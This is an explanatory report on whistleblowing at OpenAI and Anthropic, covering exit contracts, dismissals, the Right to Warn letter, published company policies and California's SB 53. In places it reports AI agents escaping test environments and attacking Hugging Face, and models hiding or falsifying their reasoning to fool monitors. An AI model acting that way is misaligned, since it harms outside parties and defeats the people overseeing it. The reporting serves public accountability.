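Frances Haugen was able to criticise Facebook partly because she had savings. Employees at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, often received most of their expected pay as a stake in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose that stake unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### How the exit contracts worked

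Start-up employees earn their equity gradually. Once a portion has "vested", they regard it as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. But while the company is private, they can't sell their shares on a stock market. They have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell shares to investors.

The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI employees' equity required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement that lasted for life. According to the first press report on the contracts, quoted in Willison (2024), "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their equity. One of these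 contracts made keeping the equity conditional on the agreement staying in effect.

The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. People who had signed could not warn colleagues or new recruits about the terms. Outsiders could not tell whether a safety researcher who left and said nothing had no complaints or had signed the contract.

Vox, the news site that broke the story, later reviewed hundreds of pages of documents. In two cases, employees had seven days to sign the exit papers, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing could affect the equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". One man refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to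 cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he could not sell.

A court might have refused to enforce the contracts. A contract normally binds people only if each side gives the other something, and OpenAI was offering equity that its employees had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that its founding documents made the equity conditional. A former employee who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had signed the release and later learned from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) also suggest that a court might not enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but they note that the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

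### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do anything a human can. He refused to sign the release. His stake was worth nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Because he hadn't signed, he could tell people what he was giving up and why, and he did so on an internet forum. Former colleagues who had signed would have broken their agreements by doing the same.

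The wider press took notice in May. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. Vox published its first story about the exit contracts on May 17.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On May 22 Vox reported that Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023, and that Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule.

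The signatures show that Altman had the chance to know, but they don't prove that he did, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, made the declaration in support of a brief by former employees. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions she had to decide.

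Altman, Kwon and another executive answered employees' questions at a meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The non-disclosure agreements remained in force.

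Publicity almost certainly caused this change. OpenAI had kept the provision for five years and dropped it within a week of the first story. Kwon's team might have removed it eventually, but that same spring a company representative was still warning a departing employee about equity. Kokotajlo kept his stake because of the coverage, but in April he could not have known there would be any.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

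### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, TIME reported. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on the subject.

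The signatories asked AI companies to commit:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits;
2. to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let them raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
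4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The Right to Warn letter argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks its signatories feared were not yet regulated. California's general whistleblower law, the most important one for OpenAI's staff, protects disclosures about violations of law.

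Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose own tests show that, with a little trickery, users could get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. An employee reports the results to the government in confidence, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal remedy, because it is unclear whether the company has broken a law.

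Their example may understate her protection, since a company that misrepresents its test results could be committing fraud against customers or investors, and she could report that. She would be less protected if the company had said nothing about the tests, and in much the same position as a Ford engineer who knew about the Pinto's fuel tank.

The signatories addressed companies, so any commitments they won would be voluntary, and a company could later withdraw them. Legislators responded separately with California's SB 53 and a federal bill introduced in 2025.

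### Secrets, speculation and the press

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth commitment. He argued that it would in effect let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they thought it right, and that companies would then trust them less. Some of an AI company's secrets are also dangerous to publish. A report on how a model helps with cyberattacks may help an attacker, and anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the company's safeguards.

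The letter says that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public, as Richard De George's conditions also require. But it doesn't define an adequate process or say when one has failed, so employees would have to decide for themselves, which is what Achiam objected to. The independent organisation in the second commitment could decide instead, but the letter doesn't name one.

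Critics, including Platformer in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, also asked what the signatories had seen. The letter lists risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, but contains no test result or internal document. It is closer to a protest than to a disclosure, under De Maria's distinction. Kokotajlo was more specific in an interview with the *New York Times*. He said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

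The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, and that AI companies had acknowledged the same risks. Outsiders could not check the first claim, but the second made it awkward for the companies to dismiss the fears as fantasy. Some of the fears have since become less speculative. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

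Bullock and Arnold support legal protection for whistleblowers but accept some limits. They favour a law that covers "substantial and specific" dangers, and acknowledge that it would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms, or disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups. They warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

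OpenAI could also argue that its staff had no need to go to the press, because it had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). But the hotline belonged to the company, and no American regulator was responsible for checking whether AI models were safe. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, observes that nearly all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. This suggests that few employees go to a reporter first. It doesn't show that official channels usually fail, because a journalist never meets the people whose managers fixed the problem.

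### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had already fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to press reports at the time, the company accused him of leaking information. Zvi's *OpenAI* lists him among seven safety researchers known to have left the company within six months.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a document on preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. According to him, OpenAI considered it confidential because of a line about the company's planning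 for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. Both sides accept that he shared a document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo contributed to his dismissal.

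If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was decisive, that would easily satisfy the contributing-factor test, even if the leak was also a genuine reason. But the memo may not have been a protected disclosure, because it reported a danger, and it isn't obvious that the weak security broke any law. He would have had a better case under the federal bill, which covers security flaws that could let foreign countries steal an AI company's technology.

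### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements might have broken the law. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards under the agreements. Some agreements also appeared to require the company's permission before an employee could give confidential information to a regulator.

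The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employer can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although the agency knew of nobody the form had silenced.

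The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI, which sell shares to investors even though the public can't buy them. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. This closely resembles one of the allegations against OpenAI.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. This was only a partial answer because a policy may not reassure someone whose contract appears to contradict it. The SEC announced no action against OpenAI over the next year.

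Even a successful complaint would have done little for the signatories of the open letter, because Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. To use that protection, an employee worried about a dangerous model would have to describe the problem as a fraud on investors, as Haugen did with Instagram.

### The policies companies have published since

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page document with a 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such policies, listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had yet to publish theirs, though some had released fragments.

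Whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, rated eight companies in November 2025 in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The table gives the ratings for the five American developers.

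| Company | Policy published by January 2026 | Quality score, November 2025 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Partly | 4.7 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |

The three Chinese companies the institute rated, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 0.5 or less. The institute couldn't read unpublished policies, so it had to rely partly on the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic, for example, described its own protections in the survey.

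OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. Between 30 and 45 days after closing certain cases, including those about retaliation, it may also check whether anyone has punished the person who reported. For AI safety, its compliance team assesses whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior management or a board committee, but OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

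OpenAI's policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome of a report no right of appeal. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle might have got no further under such a procedure. The responsible managers at Morton Thiokol had heard his evidence before they overruled him, so a compliance officer could have closed the case.

An OpenAI employee may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI lists regulators, Congress and the California attorney general, but not journalists, and its examples of misconduct include leaks to the media. In an appendix for the European Union, it acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employee in Dublin, unlike one in San Francisco, may therefore have some of the protection that the letter's fourth commitment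 asked for.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on testing and safeguarding its models. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that executive, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor how well the system works. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version of the policy with more ways to report and a route for informal questions (Anthropic, 2026).

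This standard covers only violations of rules that the company itself writes. It does not cover an employee who believes a model is dangerous even though Anthropic has followed its policy. Anthropic completely rewrote that policy in February 2026. The company says it has other policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it has not published them.

Neither company has met all four of the letter's requests. OpenAI has dropped its standard non-disparagement terms and has an anonymous hotline, but reports go to its own compliance team rather than to an independent organisation. Employees may also be unable to enforce the companies' promises. AIWI points out that an internal policy doesn't usually create legal rights, and that most American technology workers are employed at will.

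Many employees appear to doubt the promises anyway. In interviews for AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share of current and former insiders did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who distrust their employer may be more likely to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the interviews can't show how common this view is. OpenAI has also dismissed more safety researchers since Aschenbrenner. It fired three in autumn 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

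## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: internal warnings, a public resignation and three dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Altman had announced the setting the previous October. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), she had warned that it would harm users' well-being and children's safety.

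OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The Currency quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, the company says her objections to its products played no part in her dismissal.

Both explanations could be partly true. A colleague may have made a genuine complaint, and managers may have acted on it more readily because she was in their way. The contributing-factor test is designed for cases like this, but a worker must first have made a protected disclosure. California's general law protects reports of violations of the law, and writing erotica for adults is legal, so an objection to it may not be protected. Grace Pierce had much the same problem when she objected to saccharin in a medicine for infants.

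Judging which products are unwise was also part of Beiermeister's job. On the public evidence, she was an expert who dissented and lost the argument, not a whistleblower. That assessment would change if, for example, she turned out to have taken evidence of serious harm to the board.

### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little or no supervision. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

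*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures, a detail the AI critic Marcus (2026) repeats from the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Reporters saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend on anyone's memory, unlike Jeffrey Wigand's account of his talks with Thomas Sandefur.

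OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts at once when outsiders report a security flaw. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* story, includes his reply. The summary also describes independent researchers who had found ways to read OpenAI employees' messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and who said the company didn't at first take their reports seriously.

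It is hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report OpenAI published in August as showing that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test continue, so on at least one occasion noticing the problem was not enough.

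*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, however, that OpenAI replayed the attack in October to test its new monitoring systems, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a real attack, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for. Still, the two employees had asked for roughly the right remedy, though it would have worked only if someone had also been willing to stop a test and delay a product.

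These two employees are whistleblowers under Near and Miceli's definition. They first reported internally to people well above their supervisors, and later spoke to the *Times* without permission. Richard De George's conditions call for this order, although it isn't clear whether either of them went to the board. The attack on Hugging Face was over when the story appeared on September 29, but there was still harm to prevent, because OpenAI was continuing to develop more capable models.

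Marcus compares the emails to the Ford Pinto scandal and expects them to be the first exhibit in any lawsuit over the attacks. The executives' answer resembles Ford's decision to sell the car without the fixes. But Ford's crash tests had shown the failure that later killed people, whereas the warnings in the reported emails were about a weak safeguard, not a particular attack. The known damage from the attacks has also been to computer systems rather than people. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked outside computers.

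### What California says OpenAI knew

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition law, which covers misleading business practices, and on public nuisance law, which California counties had used against makers of lead paint.

Bonta's main allegation is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and told the public that it had them under control. He alleges that:

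- OpenAI knew the models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they often behaved deceptively or destructively to complete a task;
- it deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and testing them;
- it assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers;
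- it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Saying that a company "ignored" a sign implies that it knew about the danger, whereas "missed" may imply only carelessness. OpenAI's own report supports "ignored" for the escapes the company saw in late May. But someone who sees a model leave its test environment may not foresee that hundreds of agents will attack another company. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

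In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company didn't give him details of every case. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

If that is right, OpenAI had not given him its internal emails, the kind of evidence the two employees' messages provided. Discovery may eventually produce much more, as it did in the tobacco and PFAS cases. But so far the public has learned from employees, not the state, how executives responded to warnings.

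The lawsuit also affects how much protection an employee in their position would have. Poor monitoring may break no law by itself. But if OpenAI told the public it monitored its tests constantly, an employee who knew otherwise could reasonably have suspected an unlawful deception. California's general law would then have protected her if she had reported it to Bonta or to a manager with power to fix it. She would still have had no protection for talking to the *Times*. Few engineers would recognize a monitoring gap as a possible consumer-protection violation without a lawyer's help.

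### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, between the attack and the *Times* story, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives".

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving. Technology companies commonly let no equity vest in the first year, so he was probably giving up shares he had not yet earned, unlike Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. Coxon still made a sacrifice, but he doesn't seem to have faced the same kind of pressure to keep quiet.

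He revealed little that Anthropic had hidden. The Right to Warn letter had listed human extinction among the risks of AI two years earlier, and Anthropic itself warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing to sell shares to the public. None of the reports of his post mentions a test result or an internal document. He offered testimony that people inside the companies are sincere when they talk about extinction, talk that many outsiders had taken for marketing.

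Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), soon called Coxon "correct" on that point. He added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that this could happen within a few years. Their posts are good evidence that the belief is sincere and common among safety staff, but not that it is true. Researchers who choose to work on catastrophic risks are more likely than most people to believe in them.

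Unlike the tobacco executives who testified in 1994, Anthropic's leaders say similar things in public about the danger to what their critics on the staff say. The two groups disagree about whether a company that believes the technology is dangerous should keep building it.

Coxon's resignation therefore falls somewhere between exit and whistleblowing. He warned of danger at his former company to people who could act on it, but he seems to have disclosed almost nothing that the company had concealed. He is better described as a protester with inside experience, although CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video that calls him a whistleblower.

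### Congress and the New York hearing

Protest can still be effective. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports a wider reaction in Congress than earlier statements from AI company staff had drawn. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had rarely pushed for AI rules, talked on daytime television about legislation on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

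It is less clear that Coxon changed any law. Some proposals were already under way. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting an existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch", and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on AI legislation for some time. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its leaders showed no sign of hurrying. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority, which they did. One senior Democrat told Solender privately that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

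On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. CBS News said he doubled down on his warning. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the council had also arranged for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to send representatives, three of them after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities.

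One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. Like the federal programme that paid Kim Gwang-ho for reporting defects in Hyundai's engines, it would reward only reports that lead to fines. Coxon accused the companies of recklessness, not of breaking a particular rule, so the bill would not entitle him to a payment.

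Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Coxon directly. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop effective safeguards. The essay accepted part of Coxon's argument, but its call for an industry-wide slowdown doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down on its own. President Trump called such appeals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports.

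In late November the press still described Hubinger as head of alignment science, so Anthropic seems not to have punished him for agreeing with Coxon. That is to the company's credit, but it wasn't a severe test of its tolerance, because Hubinger had disclosed no secrets and had stated an opinion that his chief executive largely shares.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang managed safety programmes.

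OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it didn't disclose the details. It didn't link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

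Press reports added that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group, some of it about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The conversations took place on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Disappearing messages look suspicious in a leak investigation, but many people who work on security use them routinely. They also remove evidence that could have confirmed or ruled out a leak.

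On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and each gives a different explanation.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he and his colleagues say the company was still making up its rules during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

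Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a joint commitment to keep AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model is monitorable if people can read that reasoning and catch a dangerous plan in time. He says that board members and senior executives knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that he, too, had removed sensitive details from the document he sent to outside researchers. In both cases OpenAI and the employee disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and OpenAI's view prevailed because it was the employer.

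OpenAI gave Wang a reason unrelated to safety groups, telling her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. She also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. The IT department's records and the executive could probably confirm or refute her account, but OpenAI hasn't published any evidence.

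In the letter, they also deny that any of them leaked information for a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive to leak because the article hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This argument is plausible, but it addresses only motive. They add that colleagues were spreading a rumour about a memo to the board, which nobody at the company had ever raised with them.

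Whatever the truth about the three, they warned that their dismissals would frighten others. People who had worked with outside experts under the old understanding could no longer tell what was allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out clear rules, and feared that it would use their dismissals as an excuse to restrict outside auditors. That fear has not come true so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside the company, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

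On October 29 Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They also asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and complained that its August 31 reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Facebook had likewise left its research on teenagers out of a reply to senators in 2021. OpenAI had until November 13 to answer, and it doesn't appear to have published any answers.

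### Whether the law protected them

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, doubted that the three had any legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him explaining that California law protects employees who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He said that a disclosure to a private safety organisation or the press is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly, because he didn't know what they had shared.

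Bullock is right about who can receive protected disclosures. Even SB 53, California's newer law for AI employees, does not add private safety groups to the list. But he commented before the three dismissed employees had given their accounts, and his point applies differently to each of them.

It matters least for Wang, if OpenAI fired her over an email account. Korbak's position is odd, because OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. If he stayed within that assignment, the conversations were lawful without a whistleblower law, but he still needed protection from an employer that changed its mind about what he was allowed to say. Under the at-will rule, he had little. Balesni comes closest to the situation Bullock described, because he apparently dealt with, among others, staff at other companies, and the law gives such contact no special status.

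*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. If one of them had told a manager about a suspected violation of law, and could show that this contributed to the dismissal, the conversations with outsiders would not by themselves defeat the claim. California's general law also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she *may* go to the authorities. This rule could be relevant because Bonta issued a subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, but the letter doesn't allege that OpenAI had such a motive or identify any internal report of a violation.

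"Dismissed safety staff" is, for now, a more accurate term for the three than "whistleblowers", the term lawmakers have used. The three insist that they never gave confidential information to outsiders and did only what their jobs allowed. If this is true, they were doing authorised safety work rather than whistleblowing, and their dismissals were unfair for that reason. If OpenAI is right that they shared secrets without permission, they might be whistleblowers, but only if they did it to expose a danger, and neither side has described the case that way.

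Bullock has good reason to be cautious about whether the law *should* protect disclosures to safety groups. A private group has no legal duty to keep a secret, and anybody can start one. Yet groups like METR have expertise that few government offices can match. A narrower rule could protect employees who raise concerns with an auditor the company has let in. OpenAI already trusts those auditors with sensitive information, so the risk to its secrets would be smaller, and an employee in Korbak's position would not have to guess which conversations could get him fired.

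### Employees' fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely.

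They told her that in internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and employees who knew what releasing the models would involve feared their managers would choose profits over safety.

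This is closer to whistleblowing than Coxon's resignation was, because the sources described behaviour in models that outsiders can't examine. It is also harder to check, because Axios didn't name the sources, some of them work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or several hundred. Saying that a model is too powerful to release can also make the company that built it look good. But named people had already said some of the same things. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had warned in September that models were getting better at telling when people were watching them. According to the letter from Korbak and his colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for "pacing" AI development.

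Anonymity was probably the sources' best protection, because the October dismissals had just shown that OpenAI might dismiss someone it suspected of sharing information. Two dozen people are also harder to identify and punish than one person with a memo.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the agents that carried it out ran on models OpenAI had not released.

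## Whistleblower laws written for AI companies

Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so they may not cover a researcher who warns that an unreleased model can't be contained. California tried to fix this for AI companies in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act protects some employees of companies developing the most capable models when they report a danger, even if no law has been broken. It also requires those companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and avoid misleading the public about those risks.

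### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the threshold by late January 2026, though Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the act. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties.

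Within these companies, the clause about dangers protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
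- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

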